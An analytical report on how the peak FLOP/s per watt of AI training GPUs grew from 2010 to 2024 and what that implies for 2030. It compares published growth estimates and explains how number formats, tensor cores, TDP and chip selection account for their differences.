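# Extrapolating the peak FLOP/s per watt of training GPUs from 2010–2024 to 2030

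## The 2024 projection and the quantities behind it

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. AI developers train large models on thousands of GPUs running together for weeks or months, and the electricity this takes is one of the main limits on the size of a training run. Forecasting AI's power demand therefore requires estimating how much arithmetic future GPUs will do per unit of energy. A common starting point is peak FLOP/s per watt, which is the highest rate of arithmetic the manufacturer lists for a chip divided by the heat, in watts, that the chip's cooling must remove.

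In August 2024 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, used this ratio in a report on whether training runs could keep growing until 2030. Epoch concluded that power is likely to be the first constraint on that growth. It estimated that the peak FLOP/s per watt of GPUs used for machine-learning training had risen by about 1.28x a year between 2010 and 2024, and that if this continued, training runs would be four times as efficient by the end of the decade. That gain is about as large as one year's growth in the computation used in training runs, which Epoch put at about 4x a year.

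### Compounding 1.28x a year

If efficiency grows by a constant fraction g each year, then after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its starting value. With g = 0.28, it grows by a factor of 1.28^6 = 4.4 over the six years from 2024 to 2030, which Epoch gives as 4x. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) = 2.8 years. At the same rate, efficiency would have grown about 32x over the fourteen years from 2010 to 2024.

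Exactly fourfold growth in six years is a doubling every three years, or 26% a year. Rounding 4.4 down to 4 therefore lowers the implied growth rate by two percentage points.

The choice of six years matters more. Epoch's baseline is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022. Eight years of growth at 1.28x a year, from 2022 to 2030, would give 7.2x. Counting from 2024 is reasonable for comparing training runs, because the largest run of 2030 will presumably also use chips that have been on the market for a year or two. But the 4x then applies to the chips developers will be training on in 2030, and at the same growth rate the newest chip on sale that year would be more efficient.

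Epoch derives the 1.28x rate in a one-sentence footnote, which cites "an expansion of our previous research" and gives no chip list, number format or error range. The previous research is Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covered 47 GPUs and other AI chips that researchers commonly used between 2010 and 2023. Epoch could calculate efficiency for 43 of them, and found that FLOP/s per watt at 32-bit precision had doubled every 3.0 years, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 2.7 to 3.3 years. That is equivalent to growth of 26% a year, with a range of 23% to 29%. The 1.28x figure, or 28% a year, falls inside this range, so whatever Epoch added to the data did not move the estimate much.

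It is unclear whether the expansion is public. The obvious candidate is the hardware database documented in Epoch AI's *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024). Epoch AI released it in October 2024, two months after the projection, but the announcement does not mention the 1.28x figure. The database has also grown since then. It had over 100 accelerators when announced, and Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* now lists over 180. Anyone can download the current version and fit a trend to it, but checking the August 2024 estimate would require the snapshot that Epoch used.

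### Operations, watts and joules

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. NVIDIA, whose GPUs dominate AI training, writes TFLOPS for trillions of FLOP/s. Most of a GPU's work in AI consists of multiply-accumulate steps, in which a circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. By convention, each step counts as two operations (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

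A chip's peak FLOP/s comes from multiplying specifications together. Modal, a cloud computing company, works through the case of the H100. The chip has 132 processor blocks (NVIDIA's term is streaming multiprocessors), each with 128 cores for 32-bit arithmetic. Each core completes one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1,980 million cycles a second:

132 × 128 × 2 × 1.98 billion = 66.9 trillion FLOP/s

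This matches NVIDIA's published figure, and nobody had to run a program on the chip to get it.

A chip has several peak rates because it can store numbers in several formats and has two kinds of arithmetic circuit. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8. Fewer bits mean less precision, but also smaller circuits and less data to move. An ordinary core does one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. Since 2017, NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have also had tensor cores, which only multiply small matrices and add up the results. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a first-generation tensor core did 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, enough to multiply two 4×4 FP16 matrices and add a third.

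Since 2020, tensor cores have been able to skip some multiplications by zero. If at least two of every four consecutive values in a matrix are zero, the chip processes it in half the time, and NVIDIA advertises the doubled speed as the sparse rate. Epoch's 2023 study uses dense rates, which apply to ordinary matrices.

Thermal design power (TDP) is the heat, in watts, that a chip's cooling system must be able to carry away. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so analysts use TDP as a stand-in for power draw. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so dividing FLOP/s by watts cancels the seconds and gives operations per joule.

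NVIDIA's product page for the H100 SXM, the version used in large training servers, lists 1,979 TFLOPS for FP16 on tensor cores with sparsity and a TDP of up to 700 watts. The dense rate is half the sparse rate, or about 990 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing by 700 watts gives 1.4 trillion (1.4 × 10¹²) operations per joule, or about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the same value for the H100, but the growth rate in its title is higher than 28% a year.

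The other formats on NVIDIA's page give quite different answers for the same piece of silicon. (TF32 is an NVIDIA format with 19 bits.)

| Format on the H100 SXM | Dense peak, trillion FLOP/s | Sparse peak, trillion FLOP/s | Dense peak over TDP, trillion FLOP per joule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | none | 0.10 |
| TF32, tensor cores | 495 | 989 | 0.71 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 990 | 1,979 | 1.41 |
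| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 3,958 | 2.83 |

Efficiency rises by a factor of about 30 from top to bottom. The number 1,979 is both the sparse FP16 rate and the dense FP8 rate, so anyone who copies it from the FP16 line without noticing the asterisk overstates the chip's dense FP16 efficiency by a factor of two.

A growth rate in FLOP/s per watt is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which row it tracks. Epoch's August 2024 projection multiplies the 4x by a separate factor of 2 for the move from 16-bit to 8-bit training. This is valid only if the 4x is the gain at a fixed number format. Otherwise, the projection would count some of the benefit of smaller formats twice.

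### Where the ratio is imprecise

The numerator of FLOP/s per watt is a peak rate, which assumes the chip runs at its highest clock speed. Epoch AI's guide to its database lists two speeds for the A100, NVIDIA's leading data-center GPU of 2020: a default base clock of 1,095 MHz and a maximum boost clock of 1,410 MHz. In its H100 white paper, NVIDIA notes that peak clock and boost clock mean the same thing for its data-center GPUs. So the A100's peak of 312 trillion dense FP16 operations a second holds at 1,410 MHz. At the base clock, the rate would be 242 trillion, or 22% less.

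The assumed clock can differ between two lines of one data sheet. According to the white paper, each processor block of the H100 does twice as many tensor operations per cycle as a block of the A100, which works out to 4,096 dense FP16 operations. For 132 blocks to reach the FP16 figure of 990 trillion operations per second, the clock must run at about 1,830 MHz, while the FP32 figure assumes 1,980 MHz.

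A chip may not hold its top clock through weeks of heavy matrix multiplication, because it slows itself down when it nears its power limit. For this reason, AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in data-center GPUs, now publishes separate figures. *Understanding Peak, Max-Achievable & Delivered FLOPs* (Sander, 2025) distinguishes the theoretical peak from the "max-achievable" rate, which AMD reports together with the median clock frequency during the test. *Completing the GPU Performance Picture* (Masters, 2026) defines the max-achievable rate as the highest throughput that a GPU sustains over a range of matrix sizes, and adds a third metric for the throughput it typically attains. Real training runs also get less than the peak; Epoch's 2023 study cites a range of 20% to 70%.

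TDP is a requirement for the cooling system, and Epoch's 2023 appendix states that a chip's peak power is often higher than its TDP while its average power is lower. TDP also includes a safety margin, which each company chooses for itself. Epoch warns against using TDP for exact comparisons, particularly between chips from different designers.

Measurements suggest that TDP usually overstates the power a GPU draws during training. Mytton's *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?* reports results that Newkirk presented in 2024, in which training runs never reached the manufacturer's TDP. Mytton suggests 75% of TDP as a rule of thumb, with a wide range around it. That would put an H100 at about 525 watts.

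Some chips have no public TDP. When Epoch AI estimated the power needs of large GPU clusters, it could not find a TDP for Google's TPU v5p or for some Chinese chips. Even for NVIDIA's B300, a 2025 flagship, Del Sozzo and colleagues had to extrapolate a single GPU's TDP from the specifications of a multi-GPU system.

I expect all of this to make the ratio uncertain by some tens of percent. The choice of power limit can change the ratio by more than that, because it changes how much energy an operation actually takes.

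NVIDIA sells the H100 chip as an SXM module and as a PCIe card, which fits an ordinary server slot. NVIDIA's data sheet lists the module at 700 watts and the card at 300 to 350 watts. The card's dense FP16 peak is about 757 trillion FLOP/s, which at 350 watts is 2.16 trillion operations per joule. That is 53% more than the SXM module's figure, with the same chip design and manufacturing process.

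According to the white paper, the card has 114 active processor blocks against 132, and its peak rate implies a clock of about 1,620 MHz against 1,830. Together these lower its peak rate by 24%, while its power limit is half as high. Part of the difference in efficiency is physical, because a chip can run at a lower voltage when its clock is lower. The energy to switch a transistor rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so a 10% cut in voltage saves about 19% of the switching energy. Chip designers use this deliberately, and AMD (2022) listed tuning for low voltage among the reasons why the compute units of its MI250X had twice the performance per watt of the previous generation. But part of the 53% may not be achieved in practice, since a card with a 350-watt limit may be less able to hold its top clock under load. The size of that part can't be determined from the data sheet.

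Owners can also lower the power limit, because NVIDIA lists the TDP of both versions as "configurable". Makin and Maliakkal (2025), in *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design*, cite a supercomputing center's finding that capping GPU power at 90% of peak cut energy use by 12–15% and lengthened training by 3%. The size of that saving is doubtful, because a chip that goes from full power to 90% and runs 3% longer uses 0.90 × 1.03 = 0.93 times the energy, a saving of only 7%. A lower cap should still reduce energy use, as the physics predicts.

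These differences can change a ranking. In its October 2024 note, Epoch named Meta's MTIA chip the most efficient accelerator at FP16, with up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule, ahead of the H100 with up to 1.4 trillion. The H100 in that comparison is evidently the SXM module. The PCIe card, at 2.16 trillion, would have ranked slightly above Meta's chip.

### Why analysts use it anyway

The alternative is to measure the energy that real systems use on real tasks. *MLPerf Power* (2024) describes a benchmark that does this for machines ranging from microwatt sensors to megawatt clusters, and explains that such measurements are difficult because hardware, workloads and the interactions within a system all vary. They capture what peak FLOP/s and TDP miss, but they also depend on the software, the model and the rest of the server. To get a uniform series back to 2010, someone would have to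 find the old GPUs and run them again.

Data sheets cover the whole period. Epoch had the figures it needed for 43 of the 47 chips in its 2023 study, and it defended peak rates as an upper bound and a standard basis for comparing hardware across generations. It considered TDP a reasonably good approximation of power draw during AI training because the chips run non-stop. The ratio also makes quick comparisons possible. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, puts the computation per watt of NVIDIA's 2024 B200 at roughly three times that of the A100.

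A better defense of using nominal figures to estimate a growth rate is that constant errors cancel. Suppose every chip since 2010 has delivered 60% of its nominal operations per joule. Then every point on the trend is too high by the same factor, but the growth rate is still right. Only a change in the error over time matters, and it has to be large to make much difference. If the delivered share had fallen from 60% in 2010 to 50% in 2024, a nominal growth rate of 28% a year would correspond to a true rate of 26%.

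Inconsistent choices of chip distort the estimated growth rate more. If a line from a 2010 GPU to a high-power 2024 module rises by 28% a year, replacing that module with a low-power version that has 53% more peak FLOP/s per watt, as the H100 PCIe card has over the SXM module, raises the rate to 32%. Each chip matters less in a fit to dozens of them, but the fitted rate still changes if the mix of high-power and low-power versions shifts over the years.

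## Measured growth rates from 26 to 55 percent a year and why they differ

Published estimates of growth in peak efficiency range from 26% to 55% a year. From 2024 to 2030, the lowest rate would make chips about four times as efficient and the highest about fourteen times. The studies all divide data-sheet speeds by TDP and fit an exponential to the result, so most of the disagreement must come from which chips and which peak rates they use.

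### Fitting a straight line to the logarithm

The method assumes that efficiency E grows at a constant rate, so that E = αe^(βt), where t is the release date. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln E = ln α + βt

On a natural-log scale, exponential growth is a straight line with slope β. Ordinary least squares fits the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the chips' data points. The annual growth rate is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / β, so a slope of 0.44 means growth of 55% a year and a doubling every 1.57 years. Without the logarithm, the newest chips would dominate the fit, because they are about a thousand times as efficient as the GPUs of 2007.

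The slope has a simple formula, in which t̄ is the average release date:

β = Σ(tᵢ − t̄) ln Eᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

A chip's influence on the slope is proportional to its distance in time from t̄, so the oldest and newest chips matter most. The formula doesn't include sales, so a chip that only a few laboratories bought counts as much as a widely used one released on the same date.

Efficiency is speed divided by TDP, so the slope of its logarithm equals the slope for log speed minus the slope for log TDP, as long as all three fits use the same chips. The annual growth factor for efficiency is therefore the growth factor for speed divided by the growth factor for TDP. For example, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 speed of NVIDIA's fastest data-center GPUs grew 68.7% a year and their TDP 8.6%. Dividing 1.687 by 1.086 gives 1.55, which matches the 55.4% they report for FP16 speed per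 watt.

Researchers commonly calculate an interval around the growth rate in one of two ways. Del Sozzo and colleagues multiply the standard error of the slope, β, by e^β to get the standard error of the growth rate, then use that to calculate a 90% confidence interval. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI used bootstrapping. It drew a new random sample from the original chips, with some chips appearing more than once and others not at all, and fitted the line again. It repeated this 1,000 times and reported the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results.

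Both kinds of interval show how much the estimated growth rate depends on the scatter among individual chips. They don't account for the choice of number format, type of arithmetic circuit or starting year. They may also be too narrow when a dataset includes several versions of one chip design, because those versions are not independent evidence.

### Four estimates

The lowest estimate, 26% a year, comes from Epoch AI's 2023 study, which used the FP32 rates of ordinary cores. In October 2024, Epoch measured leading GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) at the FP16 rate of their tensor cores or equivalent circuits. It found that they had become 40% more efficient each year, doubling about every two years. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the electric power research institute EPRI with graphs by Epoch, gives the same 40% for nine widely used AI chips, with a confidence interval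 of 30% to 60%. The sample starts in 2019 according to the text, but in 2016 according to the graph's caption.

The highest estimate is 55.4% a year, from Del Sozzo and colleagues. They took the fastest NVIDIA data-center GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025, leaving out GPUs without a published price, which gave them 18 chips. They measured speed as the average of the peak rates at 16, 32 and 64 bits. They used dense rates and switched from ordinary cores to tensor cores as soon as a chip had them. The fitted trend line has an R² of 0.96 for the logarithm of efficiency. With 18 chips and standard assumptions about the errors, this implies a 90% interval of roughly 49% to 62% for annual growth.

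A fourth estimate comes from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether it is cheaper to store AI-generated images or to generate them again on request. To forecast GPU energy use, Zheng, Wang and colleagues fitted a trend to data-center GPUs from Epoch's hardware database. They found that the energy per FP16 operation fell by about 31% a year between 2016 and 2024. If an operation takes 0.69 times as much energy as it did a year earlier, a joule can power 1/0.69 = 1.45 times as many operations, so efficiency grew by about 45% a year rather than 31%.

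| Source | Chips | Years | Peak rate | Annual growth (interval) | Growth over six years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | FP32, ordinary cores | 26% (23–29%) | 4x (3.5–4.7x) |
| Epoch AI, 2024, and EPRI, 2025 | 9 leading chips | from 2016 or 2019 | FP16, tensor cores | 40% (30–60%) | 7.5x (4.8–17x) |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | NVIDIA and other data-center GPUs in Epoch's database | 2016–2024 | FP16, fastest circuit | 45% (none given) | 9x |
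| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 18 fastest NVIDIA data-center GPUs, by year | 2007–2025 | FP16 on the fastest circuit; FP32 before 2016 | 55% (about 49–62%, calculated from R²) | 14x (11–18x) |

The wide confidence interval around the 40% estimate contains the two higher estimates, so all three could be measurements of the same underlying rate. The 26% estimate lies outside that interval. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that two estimates differ by a statistically significant amount when their confidence intervals do not overlap. The 26% and 40% estimates narrowly meet that test, since the interval for the first ends at 29% and the interval for the second begins at 30%.

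### The dispute over tensor cores

The two studies' estimates of efficiency growth differ because their estimates of speed growth differ, while their estimates of power growth are similar. In its 2023 study, Epoch found that FP32 speed grew 35% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Combined with efficiency growth of 26%, this implies that TDP rose about 7% a year. That is between the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found, which were 8.6% for the fastest GPUs and 4.6% for all 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs in their dataset. Their growth rates for FP16 speed, at 62% to 69%, are nearly twice Epoch's rate for FP32.

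In their published dispute with Epoch, Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the two groups' results for speed and speed per dollar, but not for speed per watt. They find that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year across all 102 GPUs, compared with 36% in Epoch's data. For 32-bit speed, the rates are 51% and 28%.

The 36% figure for annual speed growth appears in Rahman's short analysis *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, which describes tensor cores and optimized number formats as sources of "additional improvements". If TDP grew by 5% to 9% a year, speed growth of 36% would mean efficiency growth of 25% to 30%, a range that includes the 1.28x of the August 2024 projection. When Epoch AI announced its hardware database, it also counted gains from tensor cores and smaller formats separately, and put growth in raw operations per second at only about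 20% a year.

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to this division because ordinary cores and tensor cores compete for space on the same chip. Removing some ordinary cores leaves room for more tensor cores, so one peak rate can fall while the other rises. Their example is the B300, in which NVIDIA cut back the 64-bit cores so far that the chip drops out of their main 64-bit trend. NVIDIA presumably did this to make room for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. An analyst who follows only one type of core would mistake this reallocation for a slowdown. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the higher of the two peak rates, because the two can't simply be added together.

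The argument is even stronger for efficiency than for speed, because TDP covers the whole chip. Dividing the FP32 rate of an H100's ordinary cores by its TDP counts the tensor cores' power budget but not their output. This produces a strange ranking in Epoch's 2023 dataset, where the most efficient chip at FP32 was NVIDIA's L40, a data-center card that also has graphics hardware, at 0.30 trillion operations per joule. The H100, on which developers trained many of the leading models of its time, reached only a third of that.

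Epoch had a practical reason to keep the two apart in 2023, since its dataset had only eight chips with an FP16 tensor-core rate. It compared each chip's tensor-core rate with the same chip's FP32 rate rather than fitting a growth rate to the eight chips, and found the tensor-core rate was about eight times as high on average and about fifteen times as high on the H100. This comparison treats the switch as a one-time increase, separate from the growth before and after it.

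Pooling counts that change as part of the growth rate. The effect is large for Del Sozzo and colleagues because the early part of their 16-bit series consists of FP32 rates. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs had no hardware support for FP16 before 2016 and could only emulate it in software. The series switches to native FP16 in 2016 and to FP16 on tensor cores in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that these two steps raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. They defend using FP32 rates by arguing that the older chips ran 16-bit calculations this way, and add that they do not assume formats can keep shrinking.

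If efficiency grew 26% a year from 2007 to 2025 except for one extra jump in 2017, a least-squares line fitted to one chip per year would have a growth rate of 48% a year for an eightfold jump and 56% for a fifteenfold jump. The switch to tensor cores could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between 26% and 55%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the real transition took longer than one year and the ratio between tensor and ordinary rates kept rising afterwards.

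It also shows that a high R² is weak evidence of steady growth. In the eightfold case, the points lie on two parallel lines with a gap between them, but the fitted line would still have an R² of 0.95, almost the same as the 0.96 that Del Sozzo and colleagues report.

A jump in the middle of the period also makes the fitted line steeper than a line drawn from the first chip to the last, because the fitted line tilts to pass through both the early chips and the late ones. This seems to have happened in the data. Between the first GPU in the series, the C870 of 2007, and the B300 of 2025, dense efficiency rose by a factor of about 1,000, or 47% a year. Stopping at the B200 of 2024, which is slightly more efficient than the B300, gives 51%. Both rates are below the fitted 55%.

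Del Sozzo and colleagues' dataset also shows how much the choice of peak rate matters. Their speed and TDP trends for all 102 GPUs imply efficiency growth of about 45% a year at 32 bits, where NVIDIA added tensor cores only in 2020. With the same GPUs and power ratings, growth is about 55% a year at 16 bits and about 65% with sparse rates.

Another objection to pooling is that tensor cores may fall further short of their peak rates than ordinary cores do. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, divided peak speed by TDP for NVIDIA GPUs released between 2010 and 2021. They judged the theoretical tensor-core rates too high for running trained models, so they substituted more realistic estimates for three GPUs with tensor cores before fitting their trends. If tensor cores deliver a smaller share of their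 peak, the true jump was smaller than the data-sheet figures, and so was the long-run growth in useful operations per joule. But the correction would have to be very large to remove a jump of eight to fifteen times.

Pooling gives the better estimate of how much more efficient AI chips became between 2007 and 2025, because tensor cores did the computation at the end of the period and had no counterpart at the beginning. But projecting the pooled rate forward assumes further jumps of similar size, and Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue at the same rates.

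### Which chips count

Del Sozzo and colleagues also attribute the disagreement to Epoch's mix of hardware. Epoch AI's database includes GPUs and TPUs that were used to train a notable model or that a major cloud company rents out for machine learning, along with other chips clearly made for machine learning. The 2023 dataset therefore contained gaming cards such as NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4070 as well as the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that this gives seldom-used hardware too much weight, so they include only the data-center GPUs that dominate AI work.

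Their own results suggest that the choice of chips has little effect on efficiency growth, at least within NVIDIA's data-center range. FP16 speed grew 68.7% a year across the 18 GPUs that were the fastest of their year, and 62.3% across all 102 GPUs. TDP growth was also lower for the full set, at 4.6% instead of 8.6%, because many of the additional GPUs are cards for ordinary server slots, which can supply only about 300 watts. Efficiency therefore grew about 55% a year in both sets (1.623/1.046 for the full set).

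Epoch's 2023 study also suggests that the estimated growth rate depends less on which chips are sampled than on the number format and type of core measured. Besides a few dozen machine-learning chips, it analyzed nearly 2,000 general GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, most of which had little to do with AI. The general GPUs' FP32 efficiency grew 29% a year, doubling every 2.7 years, compared with 26% a year for the machine-learning chips. That is a difference of three percentage points, while switching from FP32 on ordinary cores to FP16 on tensor cores can change the estimate by more than twenty.

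EPRI calls the 26% rate "more statistically robust" than the 40% rate because it rests on a larger and less selective dataset. But it says that dataset may be less representative of the most popular leading chips, which may be improving faster than the rest of the industry. Both points are reasonable. Forecasting the power of the largest training runs requires the efficiency of the chips used in them, and a typical machine-learning GPU may be a poor substitute. However, the 40% estimate uses only nine chips, so one or two unusual ones could shift it by several percentage points. Desislavov and colleagues' data include one such outlier, NVIDIA's T4, a 2018 GPU specialized for running trained models, which is far more efficient than every other chip of its time.

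EPRI's explanation leaves out that the two estimates also use different peak rates. The larger sample tracks FP32 on ordinary cores and the smaller one tracks FP16 on tensor cores, so the fourteen-point gap can't be read as the lead of top chips over average ones. Part of the gap may reflect tensor cores filling more of each new chip, which would raise the FP16 rate faster than the FP32 rate on any chip that has them.

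EPRI compared the two rates with recent products, but the results were inconclusive. It calculated that the B200 was about 62% more efficient than the H100, although its inputs (127% more speed and an increase in TDP from 700 to 1,000 watts) give about 59%. Over the two years between the chips' first shipments, these figures amount to 26% to 27% a year. Google's TPU v6 was 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e, which came out about thirteen months earlier, for an annual rate of around 60%. Because the rate varies this much between single generations, an estimate from nine chips will have a wide interval.

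EPRI's forecast uses the average of 26% and 40%, which is 33% a year, or 5.5x over six years. This is a defensible compromise between two plausible growth rates, but no set of chips in either study grew at 33% a year, and averaging does not resolve which kind of peak FLOP/s a forecast should use.

### The first year of the sample

A growth rate measured from before tensor cores arrived in 2017 includes the jump in efficiency they brought, while one measured from a later start includes only the growth between successive generations of them. EPRI's paper gives two start dates for its sample of nine chips, so it is unclear whether its 40% a year includes the jump. The figure excludes it if the sample starts in 2019, but a sample starting in 2016 may include a chip without tensor cores, whose low efficiency would raise the growth rate.

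Zheng and colleagues' estimate starts before the jump, with the P100 of 2016, which had FP16 arithmetic but no tensor cores. The P100 used 14.14 joules per trillion operations, the A100 of 2020 used 1.28, and the B200 of 2024 used 0.44. Efficiency therefore grew about 82% a year over the first four years and 31% a year over the next four, so the 45% from the full fit describes neither half of the period well.

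Comparing only the P100 with the B200 gives 54% a year, which is higher than the fitted rate. For the GPUs of Del Sozzo and colleagues, comparing the first and last chips gave a lower rate than the fit, because their series has a decade of chips from before the jump. Here the jump comes at the beginning, so there are few earlier chips to make the fitted line steeper, and the many later GPUs make it flatter.

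Starting in 2020 excludes the jump. From the A100 to the B200, peak FLOP/s per watt grew 31% a year. This rate comes from only two chips, but both were NVIDIA's flagships when they came out, and both figures are for dense FP16 on tensor cores. The rate is near the bottom of EPRI's interval for leading chips and only slightly above the top of Epoch's interval for FP32. Holding the number format and circuit type fixed removes most of the gap between the published estimates.

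## Where the efficiency gains of 2010 to 2022 came from

NVIDIA's best GPU for AI training did about 4 billion FP32 operations per joule in 2010. In 2022 it did 1.4 trillion FP16 operations per joule, roughly 330 times as many. Smaller transistors produced only part of this gain. The rest came from changes in chip design, above all the addition of circuits that multiply whole matrices of 16-bit numbers.

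### Six GPUs, chip by chip

NVIDIA's data sheets contain the figures needed to separate these effects: NVIDIA (2010) for the C2050, NVIDIA (2016) for the M40, NVIDIA (2019) for the V100, NVIDIA (2021) for the A100, and undated sheets for the P100 and H100. The FLOP/s rates are for dense operations, and the P100, V100, A100 and H100 are the high-power SXM modules.

| GPU and release date | TDP, watts | FP32 on ordinary cores, trillion FLOP/s | FP32, billion FLOP per joule | Best dense FP16, trillion FLOP/s | FP16, billion FLOP per joule |
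| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C2050, July 2010 | 238 | 1.03 | 4.3 | no FP16 hardware | – |
| M40, November 2015 | 250 | 7.0 | 28 | no FP16 hardware | – |
| P100, April 2016 | 300 | 10.6 | 35 | 21.2 | 71 |
| V100, June 2017 | 300 | 15.7 | 52 | 125 | 417 |
| A100, May 2020 | 400 | 19.5 | 49 | 312 | 780 |
| H100, September 2022 | 700 | 67 | 96 | 990 | 1,414 |

FP32 efficiency rose by a factor of 8.2 from the C2050 to the P100, or 44% a year. It grew only 12% a year from the V100 to the H100, and fell by 7% between the V100 and the A100.

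FP16 efficiency, by contrast, rose by a factor of 5.9 in the fourteen months between the P100 and the V100, the first of these chips with tensor cores. Both chips have a TDP of 300 watts, so the whole increase came from speed. Efficiency then grew 24% a year from the V100 to the A100 and 29% a year from the A100 to the H100, or 26% a year from the V100 to the H100. NVIDIA's launch data sheet for the V100 lists a slightly lower tensor-core rate of 120 trillion FLOP/s, which would raise that average to 27%.

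A least-squares line through the six FP32 values rises 27% a year, close to Epoch's 26% and 28%. No chip in the table improved on its predecessor at that rate, which averages about seven years of growth above 40% a year and five years near 12%. The line matches the growth of tensor-core efficiency after 2017 only by coincidence, because the two rates describe different circuits and mostly different years. A projection fitted to the FP32 trend in 2017 would have shown growth of more than 40% a year, which was too high for both kinds of core.

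These rates depend somewhat on release dates and product versions. Epoch AI's chip table, the source of the other five release dates, dates the C2050's release to July 2011, a year after the date on NVIDIA's data sheet. With the later date, FP32 efficiency would have grown 56% a year from the C2050 to the P100.

From the V100 to the H100, FP16 efficiency grew 35% a year for PCIe cards, compared with 26% for modules. The modules are probably the better guide, since low-power cards may not sustain their peak rates. NVIDIA lists the same 312 trillion FLOP/s for versions of the A100 with TDPs of 250, 300 and 400 watts.

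### Smaller transistors without lower voltage

A transistor is a switch, and turning it on and off means charging and discharging a small capacitance. Each cycle takes energy of about CV², where C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage. If N transistors run at clock frequency f and a fraction a of them switch in each cycle, the power for switching is

P = a × N × C × V² × f

Until the mid-2000s, manufacturers reduced a transistor's dimensions and its voltage together. This is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who worked out its consequences with colleagues at IBM in 1974. If every length and the voltage shrink to 0.7 of their previous values, capacitance also falls to 0.7, so the energy per switch falls to 0.7³, or 34%. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area and can run 1.4 times as fast, yet the power per unit of area stays the same.

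By the mid-2000s, designers could no longer cut supply voltage with each generation because leakage was using too much power. A transistor needs a certain threshold voltage to turn on, and lowering the supply voltage without losing speed requires lowering the threshold too. But current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold or more for each 0.1 volt taken off the threshold.

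With a fixed voltage, the same shrink reduces switching energy only to 70%. If a generation takes two years, this effect raises operations per joule by about 20% a year, compared with 71% under Dennard scaling. Fitting twice as many transistors into the same area now raises its power by 40%, even at the same clock speed. *Domain-Specific Architectures*, a textbook chapter on specialized chips, concludes that because heat and other physical limits cap a chip's power, designers can get more operations per second only by lowering the energy of each operation. NVIDIA also raised the cap. The FP32 rate of its GPUs grew 65-fold between the C2050 and the H100, with a factor of 22 from efficiency and 2.9 from higher TDP.

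All six GPUs came out after Dennard scaling ended, so that alone can't explain why FP32 growth slowed around 2017. A rough calculation helps separate the effects of physics from those of chip design. Dividing a chip's TDP by its number of transistors and its clock speed gives the average energy per transistor per clock cycle. Each FP32 core performs two operations per cycle, so the chip's FP32 operations per joule equal twice its number of FP32 cores per transistor, divided by that energy.

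The transistor counts come from TechPowerUp's *Tesla C2050*, AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla M40 & M4 Server Cards* and, for the three newest chips, the *H100 white paper*. The clock speeds below are calculated from NVIDIA's FP32 peaks. An attojoule (aJ) is 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

| GPU | Manufacturing process | Transistors, billion | Clock, GHz | Energy per transistor per cycle, aJ | FP32 cores per billion transistors |
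| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C2050 | 40 nm | 3.1 | 1.15 | 67 | 145 |
| M40 | 28 nm | 8.0 | 1.14 | 27 | 384 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 1.53 | 9.3 | 243 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 54.2 | 1.41 | 5.2 | 128 |
| H100 | 4N (5 nm class) | 80 | 1.98 | 4.4 | 211 |

From the C2050 to the V100, energy per transistor per cycle fell by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 33% a year. From the V100 to the H100, it fell by a factor of 2.1, or 15% a year. The early gain is larger than shrinking transistors at constant voltage would produce. One reason is that NVIDIA began using FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised channel, in its data-center GPUs with the P100. FinFETs leak less current, so they can run at a lower voltage.

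Energy per transistor is an imperfect measure of manufacturing progress, because it also depends on how many transistors switch in a typical cycle and how much power the memory uses. Tensor cores raise it by keeping more of the chip busy. NVIDIA also set the H100's peak clock 40% above the A100's, and a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy used per transistor. The manufacturing process therefore probably improved by more than 15% a year after 2017, and NVIDIA used part of the improvement to raise clock speeds.

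### What NVIDIA built with the transistors

The last column of the table explains much of the rest. Between the C2050 and the M40, the number of FP32 cores per billion transistors rose by a factor of 2.7, which contributed slightly more to FP32 efficiency than the fall in energy per transistor did.

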